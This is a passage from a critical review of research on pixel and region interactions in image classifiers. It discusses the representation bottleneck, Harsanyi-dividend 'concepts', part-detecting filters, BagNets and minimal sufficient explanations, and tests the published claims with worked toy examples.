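Cheng and colleagues also sorted photographs from ImageNet's validation set into four types. For each image, they averaged the absolute interaction over pairs with 90% of the regions visible, and divided it by the difference between the scores for the complete and the fully masked picture:

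$$\eta=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[\,|I^{(0.9n)}(i,j)|\,\big]}{|v(N)-v(\varnothing)|}.$$

They measured η with ResNet-50 networks and called images with high values global and images with low values local. To separate shapes from textures, they used the confidence of two other networks, one biased towards shape and one towards texture. Their examples of each type are as follows:

| | Global (high η) | Local (low η) |
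|---|---|---|
| Shape | Hourglass, iron | Mountain bike, rocking chair |
| Texture | Red-breasted merganser, black grouse | Rape blossom, stone wall |

According to the researchers, hourglasses score high because they are rigid and look alike, so a network can learn the complete shape. Mountain bikes score low because local shapes are enough to recognise them. The merganser, a duck, scores high because the network combines the bird with the ocean around it, and losing either one hurts the classification. Rape blossom scores low because any small patch of it is good evidence for the class.

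These explanations are plausible, but we can't use η to distinguish them from other explanations. The merganser and the hourglass both count as global, although the merganser explanation depends on the object's surroundings and the hourglass explanation on the object itself. Neither the part hypothesis nor the global hypothesis covers interactions between an object and its surroundings, such as a duck and the sea.

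The mountain bike's low score is also ambiguous. Masking two small cells in a nearly complete picture leaves both wheels and most of the frame visible, so a classifier that relied on their arrangement could still recognise the bike. Similarly, a classifier that recognised an 8 by its loops could still do so with two pixels missing.

The researchers chose the examples after calculating the scores, which makes it easy to find an explanation that fits. A more convincing test would have people mark rigid objects and informative backgrounds without seeing η, then check how well their marks predict it.

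### The representation bottleneck

Cheng and colleagues compared networks trained on different tasks, while *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (ICLR 2022) reports a pattern that many networks share. For that paper, researchers divided images into 16 × 16 patches and measured interactions in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Interactions were strong when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were visible, and weak when about half were visible.

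The researchers call this a representation bottleneck, meaning that networks have trouble learning patterns of intermediate complexity. People, they say, get a lot from half a picture but recognise little from a few scattered patches and learn little more from the last few patches that complete it. This comparison is based on an illustration with a horse, not on measurements of people.

The sampled pairs were all within two patches of each other, so the strong high-order interactions in these curves are between close neighbours and can't be evidence that distant regions interact.

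The researchers explain the U by the number of possible contexts. There is only one context at order 0 and one at order n − 2, but a huge number in between. Each context pushes the network's weights in some direction during training. If these directions average to zero and are independent of each other, they mostly cancel, and the strength with which a network learns interactions of order m is proportional to

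$$F^{(m)}=\frac{n-m-1}{n(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}.$$

With 256 patches, this formula makes learning at order 13 about fifty billion times weaker than at order 0, a far steeper drop than in the measured curves. To match those curves, the researchers replace n with a smaller number because they consider the features inside a network highly redundant. The adjustment may be reasonable, but it also suggests that the contexts are far from independent. Two random half-visible versions of a picture share about half their visible patches, so they probably push the weights in similar directions.

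Cancellation can also affect the measurement, because the strength at a given order is the absolute value of an average over contexts, so positive and negative interactions offset each other. Nothing can cancel at the lowest and highest orders, which have only one context each. For the rule that needs any five of ten cells, the interaction is 5 in some contexts and −5 in others, but the average stays within about 0.6 of zero at every order, so a network that had learned this rule perfectly would appear to have hardly any interactions.

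Cheng and colleagues found signs of such cancellation in ResNets with standard filters. They divided the absolute value of the summed interactions by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 when the sign never changes between contexts, and it was lower at middle orders than at low ones. The dip in the U is therefore weak evidence that networks fail to learn patterns of moderate size.

The choice of baseline may also matter, because filling masked regions with a fixed value can introduce new features (*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, 2024).

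The high end of the U also matters less than it appears to. The researchers show that the network's output is the score for a blank picture, plus the separate effects of single patches, plus a weighted sum of the interactions of every order. The weight of order m is proportional to n − m − 1, as in the Shapley Taylor index. With 256 patches, an interaction of the lowest order therefore contributes 255 times as much to the output as an equally strong interaction of the highest order.

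### Do high-order networks know more about structure?

To find out what the different orders are good for, the bottleneck study trained networks to favour some orders over others. A "high-order" network was penalised for any confident classification based on what a random half of the patches added to a blank picture. A "low-order" network was penalised for relying on what changed when the visible share of patches rose from 70% to 100%. Accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 reached 90.8% with high-order training, 90.0% with low-order training and 90.5% with normal training.

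They then tested the networks on pictures masked in two ways. Hiding random patches breaks up the object, while hiding the border and keeping a block in the centre preserves more of its layout. High-order networks had the largest advantage on the central blocks, and the researchers concluded that high-order interactions encode global structure.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the high-order networks were trained to be uncertain about randomly masked pictures. Their low accuracy on such pictures is an intended result of that training, and it would create the gap whether or not they had learned anything about structure. The low-order networks, which had learned not to depend on the last 30% of the patches, did about as well or better with random masking. Keeping a single block in a random position gave similar results for the high-order networks, but that test has the same problem.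 A block also preserves both complete parts and their arrangement, so even a fair version of the test couldn't distinguish the part hypothesis from the global one.

Memorisation explains later results at least as well as object structure does. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, a December 2025 extension of the same work, reports that high-order networks fitted their training images closely but had larger gaps between training and test loss. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.76 with high-order training, 0.58 with normal training and 0.38 with low-order training. If high-order interactions mainly captured structure shared by objects of a class, we would expect them to help with new images.

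*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) reaches a similar result but defines order as the number of regions in the interacting set itself, so a pattern of two patches is never high-order. Networks mostly learned small sets first. Larger sets, whose effects partly cancelled each other, appeared later in training, when the networks were overfitting.

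### Network designs and newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat the bottleneck as a defect to repair. In *MogaNet*, they describe a convolutional network meant to strengthen middle-order interactions. One of its modules uses three filters that read pixels at increasingly wide spacings and span 5, 9 and 19 positions. The researchers assign these filters to low, middle and high orders. But wider spacing increases the distance over which a filter combines information, whereas order is the number of regions that have to be visible.

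A MogaNet with 25 million parameters classified 83.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 82.1% for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 29 million. Its middle-order interactions were also stronger than those of a baseline model. But removing the set of differently spaced filters lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, and better accuracy doesn't show that the researchers have interpreted the orders correctly. They also found that SLaK, a network with filters 51 positions wide, still had weak middle-order interactions, so wider filters alone don't produce them.

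Researchers don't agree on which order corresponds to an object's overall shape. Cheng and colleagues associate global shapes with high orders, and components such as a bicycle frame with middle orders. Li and colleagues instead associate global shape with middle orders, and the memorisation of rare outliers with high orders. The disagreement is hard to settle because order doesn't measure how much of an object a pattern covers.

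Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, report that training a network to reconstruct hidden patches improves the middle-order interactions it learns. This may be because the network has seen many partly hidden pictures in training and so responds more sensibly to the half-masked ones used in the measurement.

The U appears in vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. The 2025 extension of the bottleneck study found it in five kinds of transformer (ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT and Swin), though these designs date from 2020 to 2022.

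*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* is more informative about distance because it directly restricts attention by distance. ViT-B/16, the transformer that depended less on long-range attention, classified 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly but scored 24% on recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts. So a network can classify most photographs correctly without being good at using the arrangement of parts.

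An experimenter could make a similar comparison for interactions by measuring near and far pixel pairs separately at every order and checking whether far pairs gain more as the context grows. The published curves either average over all pairs or leave out the distant ones.

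## Interactions measured between labelled parts such as eyes, nose and mouth

If an image is divided into about ten regions instead of a thousand cells, a computer can run the network on every subset of them, since ten regions have only 1,024 subsets. An experimenter then doesn't have to sample contexts or stop at pairs. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which also produced the bird-head and bottleneck studies, has built a research programme on this method. For each image, the group calculates the Harsanyi dividend of every set of regions, which is the effect that appears only when the whole set is visible. It keeps the few large dividends and calls them concepts that the network encodes.

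### How the dividends rebuild the output

Suppose a face classifier gives these scores when only some of the left eye L, the right eye R and the mouth M are visible:

| Visible regions | Score | Dividend of exactly this set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| L | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 1 |
| L, R | 4 | 2 |
| L, M | 2 | 0 |
| R, M | 2 | 0 |
| L, R, M | 7 | 2 |

The two eyes together score 4, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate scores, so the dividend of {L, R} is 2. The full face scores 7. Single regions and pairs account for 5 of this, so the dividend of all three regions together is 2.

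To get the score of any masked picture, we add the dividends of every set that is completely visible. With the mouth masked, these are 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. With the left eye masked, they are 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 2. In general,

$$v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq S}D(T).$$

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that the dividends add up to the network's score for every masked version of an input, and conclude that the dividends faithfully capture the network's logic. The proof is correct, but it would hold for any function, even one that gave each masked input a random score, because each dividend is defined as whatever part of the score the smaller sets leave unexplained.

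Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, raise this objection to their own group's work. They accept that the dividends might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. They argue against this by trying to show that only a few dividends are large and that the same ones appear in different images and networks.

### Glasses, birds and threes

Li and Zhang trained convolutional networks on three two-class image tasks: telling faces with glasses from faces without (CelebA, celebrity photographs), birds from patches of background cropped around them (CUB-200-2011), and handwritten threes from other digits (MNIST).

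The researchers chose the regions by hand in 50 faces, 20 birds and 100 images of the digit 3. They divided each face into nine regions (forehead, two eyes, nose, two cheeks, mouth, chin and hair) and each bird into eight (head, neck, throat, wing, tail, leg, belly and breast). To mask a region, they replaced it with the dataset mean, or with black for digits. The regions didn't cover the background, so the researchers averaged each dividend over backgrounds that ranged from fully masked to fully visible. They used log odds as the output, which avoids the ceiling on probabilities near 1.

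A dividend counted as large if it was more than 5% of the largest one in the same input. About 20 to 80 dividends passed this threshold. A face divided into nine regions has 511 non-empty sets of regions, so between 4% and 16% of the possible dividends would be large. This is a small share, but it is still a long explanation of how a classifier uses nine regions to classify whether someone wears glasses. Nine single regions and 36 pairs make only 45 sets, so a list of 80 has to include larger sets. The threshold could also exclude many small dividends with a large combined effect. For example, 400 dividends, each 2% of the largest, would add up to eight times the largest if they all had the same sign.

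To test transfer between images, Li and Zhang raised the threshold to 10% and compiled a dictionary of the sets that most often had large dividends within a class. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 sets covered more than 60–80% of the large dividends in an average input.

Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because the researchers seem to have tested each dictionary on the same inputs they compiled it from. If each of 50 faces had 50 large dividends scattered at random over the 511 sets, the 100 most common sets would cover about a third of those dividends. The reported overlap is well above that, so the transfer is probably real. But the dictionaries can also contain single regions. If the left eye matters in every picture of someone with glasses, this raises the coverage but isn't evidence about interactions.

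Transfer between networks depended heavily on the threshold. For two VGG-13 networks trained on the digits from different starting weights, 61% of the dividends above the 5% threshold in one network were also large in the other. At a 30% threshold, this rose to 95%. Sets chosen at random usually overlapped by less than 5%. The strongest effects are therefore stable across training runs, but many of the weaker "concepts" are specific to one run.

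The researchers also checked whether each set's dividend kept the same sign across images. On average, a set's more common sign accounted for over 80% of the cases in which its dividend was large. This measure can't fall below 50%, and a set whose dividend is large in only one image automatically gets 100%. The researchers reduced this second problem by giving more weight to sets that frequently had large dividends.

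### What the concepts might mean

The face task makes it hard to connect these interactions to the structure of a face. Glasses cover both eyes and the bridge of the nose, so a network that detects glasses will probably show interactions between those three regions. These interactions would come from the glasses, and a network trained to recognise people might not have them.

In another experiment, Li and Zhang found that interactions also depend on the task. They coloured the birds blue and the backgrounds red, then trained AlexNet, ResNet and VGG networks to separate the two. The birds still had their heads, wings and tails, but interactions between several regions made up a smaller share of the total strength than in networks trained on the original pictures. The networks could tell birds from backgrounds by colour, so they reached 100% accuracy without combining regions much.

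The sets of parts are clearer in the group's examples from three-dimensional models of motorbikes, where the networks classify objects from point clouds and the regions are parts such as the light, the seat and the front wheel. The set of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the "motorbike" score in all five of Li and Zhang's examples. But the set of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it, which is strange if the set is a concept of a motorbike. The parts are probably redundant. If two of them already identify the motorbike, the third adds less than expected, and the dividend becomes negative. We can infer from a large dividend that the regions depend on each other, but we still have to work out why.

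### Proofs that few dividends are large

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023), the group tries to prove that sparsity is normal in trained networks. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Sets of more than M regions have no dividend.
- The average output never falls as more regions become visible.
- The average output doesn't drop too steeply when regions are masked. With m′ of m regions left, it keeps at least a fraction (m′/m)ᵖ of its value, for some constant p.

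The argument works with totals. Let A_k be the sum of the dividends of all sets of k regions. If m of the n regions are visible at random, the chance that a given set of k is completely visible is the same for every such set, so the average output is

$$\bar v(m)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}A_k.$$

If the average output rises gently with m, the totals A_k can't be very large. A limited total allows only a limited number of large dividends, provided that positive and negative ones don't cancel too much. For example, if the dividends of one size are all positive and add up to 10, at most 100 of them can be 0.1 or more. If they cancel so much that the total of 10 is only a tenth of their combined magnitude, up to 1,000 could have a magnitude of 0.1 or more.

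Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the second and third assumptions on language models, with ten words from each sentence as the inputs. The average output rose steadily in 85–90% of sentences. The models had about 30 to 50 large dividends out of 1,024, while the proof allowed about 180 to 290. The proof rules out large dividends for most of the possible sets but doesn't explain why the actual number is so much lower. For the first assumption, they set M to 9, which excludes only the set of all ten words.

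They also describe cases where the dividends are not sparse. Suppose a classifier recognises the sky, with a score of 5, if any of ten patches is blue. Each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of patches then has a dividend of 5 or −5, although the rule is simple. The group therefore adds a second kind of effect, called an OR interaction, which appears when at least one region in a set is visible, so that a single effect describes the sky rule.

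Adding OR interactions makes the explanations shorter, but it also allows different explanations to fit the same outputs. Ten regions give 1,024 outputs, which an explanation can now distribute over about twice as many effects. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, choose the effects with the smallest total absolute strength that reproduce every output within a small error. They acknowledge that this procedure favours sparse explanations, but argue that the fit could still have turned out dense. A comparison with scrambled outputs would show how much of the sparsity comes from the procedure and how much from the network.

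The choice of masking also affects sparsity. Ren, Li and colleagues write that the number of large dividends depends on the baseline values used for masking as well as on the network. They then adjust these values within a small range to make the dividends sparser. This is reasonable if the aim is a short explanation, but it makes sparsity weaker evidence about how the network works.

The 2026 preprint replaces the earlier assumptions with two conditions. The average output has to rise as more regions become visible, and its rate of increase can't change abruptly. These conditions are more convincing for images because the researchers also checked them on image classifiers, and they report that both hold for most inputs. Their bound also depends on how much the effects cancel. In convolutional networks, on average about a quarter of the total strength remains after cancellation.

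All of these proofs rely on averages over every set of a given size, and none uses the shapes or positions of the regions. The same bound applies whether a region is an eye, a square or scattered pixels, as long as the average output meets the proofs' conditions. So if the proofs explain why interactions are sparse, sparsity isn't evidence that networks divide objects into parts.

### What drawing the parts beforehand decides

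Once an experimenter draws a region around each eye, the method can detect that the two eyes interact, or that an eye interacts with the mouth. But like any method whose regions are as big as the parts, it can't detect that the pixels within one eye belong together.

Li and Zhang drew the parts because they needed a small number of regions, and because they needed regions that correspond from one image to the next to compare images. They don't claim to have shown that networks discover parts, but a reader could easily get that impression from a list of "concepts" made of noses and mouths.

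A toy example shows that we can't use sparsity to judge whether the regions are the right ones. Classifier A from earlier adds 2 for each eye and 1 for the mouth, and an eye counts only if both halves are visible. With a region around each eye and one around the mouth, there are three non-zero dividends and no interactions. If one region instead covers the outer halves of both eyes and another covers the inner halves, neither adds anything alone, but together they add 4. The non-zero dividends are then 4 for this pair and 1 for the mouth. These regions make no sense as parts, but they give two non-zero dividends instead of three, and one of the two is an interaction that exists only because we cut the eyes in half.

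Zhang, Ren and Lou report that a dictionary of 100 AND and OR interactions between the nine face parts covers 83.0% of the large effects in 50 faces with glasses. Random effects would give between about 20% and 40%, depending on how many are large in each face. This is good evidence that the network treats different faces in similar ways. But the parts correspond across faces because people labelled them, and the researchers didn't compare them with other regions that also correspond, such as horizontal strips at fixed heights on the face, which might transfer just as well.

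### A plain grid and automatic segments

The group has also used regions that nobody labelled. In an appendix, Li and Zhang used SLIC, an automatic method, to divide CelebA faces into superpixels, small patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks trained to detect glasses still had sparse dividends. They found that the large dividends were usually meaningful to people, and give "half face" and "two eyes" as examples.

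Superpixels provide a better test than labelled parts, because they could have combined in ways that meant nothing to a person. The test is also much less precise. Superpixels differ from face to face, so there is no obvious way to decide when two images share the same set, and the claim that these concepts transfer rests on examples. Superpixels also tend to follow visible edges, which often coincide with the edges of parts. "Half face" isn't a part in the usual sense, and if it is typical, it fits the global hypothesis at least as well as the part hypothesis.

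Zhang, Ren and Lou used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and divided the features of an early layer in VGG-16 and three ResNets into a plain 5 × 5 grid. They took the ten blocks with the highest average activation as regions and always kept the other 15 visible. Across the image, language and point-cloud models they tested, the average number of large effects ranged from 10 to 79, out of about 2,000 possible AND and OR effects. The 100 strongest effects reproduced the outputs for all masked versions with an R² of about 0.997, so the many small effects seem to matter little, even together.

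Arbitrary squares also give sparse interactions, so sparsity doesn't depend on labelled parts. This supports the group's general theory but removes a possible argument for the part hypothesis. A good fit with few effects doesn't require interactions, because a classifier that only added up the contributions of the ten blocks would fit perfectly with ten effects.

The grid is also too coarse to discover parts. For a picture 224 pixels wide, each block covers about 40 by 40 pixels, which could contain a whole bird's head. The researchers masked features instead of pixels, and the early layers had already mixed nearby pixels, so some information about a masked block probably remained in its neighbours.

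The clearest result without part labels is that networks trained on different pictures share more of their effects for single regions than for large combinations of regions. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of Tiny ImageNet and compared the large effects found in each network for the same images. Effects found in both networks made up more than 70% of the strength for single regions, but about 33% for sets of six.

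This may not count against the global hypothesis, even though a pattern that covers a whole object probably involves many regions, because large sets are harder to measure. The dividend of six regions adds and subtracts 64 outputs, so if each output contains independent random noise, the noise in the dividend is eight times as large as in a single output. Ren, Gao and colleagues point out that noise can destroy sparsity in this way. The two networks might share the large patterns that matter and differ only in small irregularities that the calculation magnifies.

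The group's exhaustive method could still test the part hypothesis if the regions were smaller than the parts. An experimenter could place five cells on a nose and five on the cheek next to it, leave the rest of the face visible, and calculate all 1,024 outputs. Some pairs of cells within the nose would be as far apart as pairs that cross its boundary, so the comparison could control for distance. A network that recognises people would be best for this test, since detecting glasses probably doesn't require treating the nose as a unit.

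No independent group seems to have tested these claims about image parts directly. Other researchers have used similar tools for different purposes. *ProxySPEX* (2025) looks for sparse interactions in language models, and *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) measures interactions between branches of a residual network by switching the branches on and off. This suggests that sparse interactions are useful outside Zhang's group, but neither method can show whether an image classifier divides a face into eyes and a nose.

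### Filters that respond to parts

An older line of research examines convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors that the network applies at every position of an image. If some filters respond mainly to wheels or heads, the network has learned something about those parts even though nobody labelled them during training. Researchers add the labels afterwards, so they may find that the filters don't match the labelled parts.

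*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) tested whether individual filters in AlexNet, further trained to detect objects, act as part detectors. The researchers used PASCAL-Part, a dataset with boxes around 105 kinds of parts. They trained a correction that moved and resized the area a filter responded to so that it fitted the part better, and they searched for combinations of filters that worked well together. Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts emerged, mostly large parts or ones that distinguish an object well, such as torsos, heads and wheels.

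They also showed people the ten images of each class that activated each filter most strongly, and asked whether the highlighted areas had anything in common. For a given class, an average of 7% of the filters responded to an object part. About 10% responded consistently to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together, but most showed no consistent pattern.

Of the filters that mattered most for recognising an object, about nine per class, 40% responded to parts. This may be why earlier researchers, who looked at a few striking examples, thought that part detectors were common. It also gives the part hypothesis some support that the 7% figure does not, since interactions in the output should depend mostly on the filters that affect the output. But most of these important filters responded to something other than a part, or to nothing that people could name.

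In light of more recent work, the 7% figure looks like a poor estimate of what networks represent. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a network could represent a part clearly without having a filter for that part alone. Researchers separate these mixed responses with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much larger collection. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that using larger collections and allowing fewer features to be active at once help to find more units that respond to one kind of thing.

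*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes sparse autoencoder features as often corresponding to a part, a texture or an element of a scene, so parts are only one of the things that networks learn to represent. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which studies a model that matches images with text, the features include blond hair, land and water backgrounds, and pictures that contain writing. Some features don't have a clear location in the image, which makes it risky to name them from the patches that activate them most.

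A part feature also doesn't guarantee strong interactions within the part. If the feature responds in proportion to how much of an eye is visible, the effects of the eye's two halves may add without any interaction between them. The other eye may also make up for any loss, as in toy classifier C.

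## Whether classifiers add up evidence from patches or need several patches together

A classifier could score each small patch of a picture separately and add up the scores, without checking whether a beak and a wing appear together. The patches would then contribute to the score without interacting, as the two halves of an eye can. Researchers have built classifiers like this to find out how accurate they can be and how closely ordinary networks resemble them.

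### A classifier that can't combine distant patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNets, convolutional networks that classify a picture by averaging evidence from small patches. The name refers to the "bag of words" method, which classifies documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. Before deep learning, image classifiers of this type had the right class among their five best guesses (top-5 accuracy) for up to 75% of ImageNet pictures.

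Brendel and Bethge made BagNets by replacing most of the 3-by-3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters. A 3-by-3 filter combines neighbouring positions, so after many layers a single feature can depend on pixels that are far apart. *This actually looks like that* (2024), which builds on BagNets, reports that a feature in an ordinary ResNet-50 can depend on an area of 427 by 427 pixels, which is larger than the usual 224-by-224 picture. In a BagNet, each final feature depends only on a patch of q by q pixels, where q is 9, 17 or 33.

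The network calculates 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier converts them into one score per class. The logit for each class is its average score over all patches. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's, with 17-pixel patches that each cover about 0.6% of the picture. It was 87.6% with 33-pixel patches, which each cover about 2%.

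Because the evidence comes from separate patches, Brendel and Bethge could look up which patches counted most for each class. For flamingos, they mostly showed beaks, and for book jackets, they mostly showed text. For the tench, a fish that people like to hold up in photos, they often showed fingers in front of a greenish background.

We can see why distant patches don't interact by writing the logit as an average over P patches, where e(x_p) is the evidence from patch p:

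$$z(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}e(x_p).$$

Suppose regions i and j are more than q pixels apart, so no patch contains both. A patch that contains only i gives evidence a when i is visible and b when i is masked, regardless of j. Its contribution to the interaction is proportional to a − a − b + b = 0. The same is true of patches that contain only j or neither region, so the interaction is exactly 0 in every context. It is no longer 0 after the softmax, because the softmax isn't linear.

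Pixels in a BagNet can interact only within a patch, so all interactions are short-range. They can still be strong, because the evidence from a patch can depend on its pixels in any way. Pixels within a small eye can interact, and so can pixels on either side of the boundary between the eye and the cheek, but pixels on opposite sides of a wheel 100 pixels wide can't. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bike than an ordinary photograph of a bike would.

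The exact amount of evidence in each patch doesn't matter much. When Brendel and Bethge used a threshold to reduce every patch score to 0 or 1, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original for some thresholds. So a network can do well on ImageNet by doing little more than counting how many small patches favor each class.

### Masking patches together and separately

An ordinary network might still combine distant patches, even if ImageNet doesn't require it. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, two ResNets and DenseNet-169, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. They divided each picture into a grid and masked every second patch in every second row, about a quarter of the picture, by replacing each patch with its average colour. They masked these patches one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the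 separate falls in the logit with the fall from masking them all.

With two patches, the comparison gives the interaction directly. If everything else stays visible,

$$\text{joint fall}-\text{sum of separate falls}=-\Delta_{ij}v(N\setminus\{i,j\}).$$

In toy classifier B, which needs both eyes and the mouth, masking either eye lowers the score by 5 points, and masking both also lowers it by 5. The separate drops add up to 10, so the interaction is 10 minus the joint drop of 5, or 5. With more than two patches, the comparison also includes the effects of larger groups. An effect that needs k of the masked patches counts once in the joint drop and k times in the sum of the separate drops.

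Brendel and Bethge found few interactions in VGG-16 between patches more than about 30 pixels apart. They found more such interactions in the deeper and more accurate networks they tested.

A correlation is a weak test of additivity, though. If the separate falls add up to 2, 3 and 4 in three pictures and the joint falls are 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1, even though half the joint effect in each picture comes from interactions. A high correlation shows that we can predict the joint effect from the separate ones, but it doesn't rule out interactions between the patches.

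The test also changes the size and number of the patches along with their spacing. In a picture 224 pixels wide, it masks 16 patches if they are 28 pixels wide, but only 4 if they are 56 pixels wide. The weaker interactions at larger spacings could come from any of these three changes.

Masking many patches can also create a pattern that no single masked patch has. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, cite a finding that ResNets are more likely to mistake a picture with randomly masked patches for a maze or a crossword. Brendel and Bethge's average colours stand out less than plain black or grey, but a regular grid of flat squares could have a similar effect. Some of the ResNets' extra interaction might therefore come from the grid.

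Brendel and Bethge also used the BagNets' evidence to choose which parts of a picture to hide from the other networks. They masked the 100 most important 8-by-8 patches according to the 17-pixel BagNet, about 13% of the picture. The average probability of the leading class was then 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. When they masked according to a standard saliency map instead, the averages were 0.37, 0.53 and 0.60. The other networks evidently rely on many of the same places as the BagNet, although they may combine the evidence differently.

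### Transformers and later attempts to add up patches

The 2019 experiments didn't include vision transformers, which can combine distant patches from the first layer. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared a ResNet-50 with the transformer ViT-B/16. They showed each network one patch at a time, added up the resulting features and compared the sum with the features for the whole picture. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated:

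| Patch width in pixels | ResNet-50, grey masking | ResNet-50, layer masking | ViT-B/16, grey masking | ViT-B/16, hidden patches dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 56 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Layer masking, the researchers' own method, hides the masked region again at every layer and fills in its border from the neighbouring values, so the network processes only the visible region. The choice of masking has a large effect. For 32-pixel patches, the ResNet's similarity is 0.49 with grey masking and 0.71 with layer masking.

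The researchers attribute the transformer's low values to attention. Attention probably explains part of the difference, but the comparison exaggerates it. ViT-B/16's features can be negative while ResNet-50's can't, so two unrelated lists of features look more alike in the ResNet.

The sum also includes the network's response to a blank picture once for every patch, which means 196 times with 16-pixel patches. Even a perfectly additive network could therefore score badly if that response was large. This is a concern for the transformer because Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the magnitude of its features stayed about the same however little of the picture was visible.

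*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* gives better evidence about distance. DINOv2-B/14 kept its score for recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts when it could only use attention between patches more than two steps (28 pixels) apart. So the finding that long-range interactions are weak in VGG-16 doesn't apply to vision models in general.

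Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, describe the Hindered Transformer, which is designed to add up evidence from patches as BagNets do. It processes image patches without mixing them by attention. A separate token collects information from the patches at each layer, and the final logit is the sum of their contributions. The researchers report a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and ease of explanation on six datasets, including ImageNet.

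But patches can interact even when a classifier sums their contributions, because the size of one contribution can depend on the other patches. In the Hindered Transformer, attention weights each patch relative to all the others. Suppose patches 1 and 2 each have a value of 4, the rest of the picture has a value of 0, and attention gives one unit of weight to each of them and two units to the rest. The output is the weighted average, (4 + 4)/4 = 2. If we drop one of the two patches, the output is 4/3, and if we drop both, it is 0. The interaction is 2 − 4/3 − 4/3 + 0 = −2/3.

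This negative interaction arises whatever the patches show, because the weights have to add up to 1 and removing one patch increases the weight of the other. BagNets avoid this because they give every patch the same fixed weight.

### The smallest sets of patches that are enough

Brendel and Bethge masked the same grid of patches in every picture. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, instead searched each picture for the fewest patches a classifier needs. They divided pictures into a 7-by-7 grid and looked for "minimal sufficient explanations", which are sets of patches that keep the probability of the predicted class at 90% or more of its value for the full picture. Removing any patch from such a set takes the probability below that threshold.

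Because 49 patches have far too many subsets to test them all, the researchers used beam search. It starts with several promising patches, adds one patch at a time to each, and keeps only the best few sets at every step. The search uses a saliency map to choose which patches to try, so it can miss sufficient sets where the map shows little importance.

For 80% of ImageNet's validation pictures, VGG needed at most 10 patches, or about a fifth of the picture. Many pictures had more than one sufficient set of patches. Shitole and colleagues describe this as an OR of ANDs, because the classifier needs every patch in a set but can use any of the sets. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three regions each led to a confident, correct prediction.

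It isn't clear how common such alternatives are, because two of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. The researchers report an average of about two sets per picture when the sets can't overlap, but also that 79% of pictures have only one. When two sets could share one patch, the average rose to about 4.5.

*DD-CAM* (2026) applies the same idea to a network's internal units instead of patches. It borrows a software testing method that repeatedly removes parts of an input until only those needed to trigger a fault remain. In tests on six convolutional networks and two vision transformers, it outperformed all the compared methods in 15 of 18 evaluations. This suggests that small sufficient sets are still useful for explaining predictions, although finding one smallest set doesn't show whether another would have worked equally well.

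### Compositional and disjunctive networks

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used these sets to compare networks. They found sufficient sets for 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using a blurred copy of each picture as the baseline. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller sets, or sub-explanations, that kept at least 80%, 70%, 60% or 50% of the network's confidence on the full picture.

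They call a network compositional if its confidence builds up from several patches and falls gradually as patches are removed, and disjunctive if any one of several small sets of patches is enough for a confident prediction.

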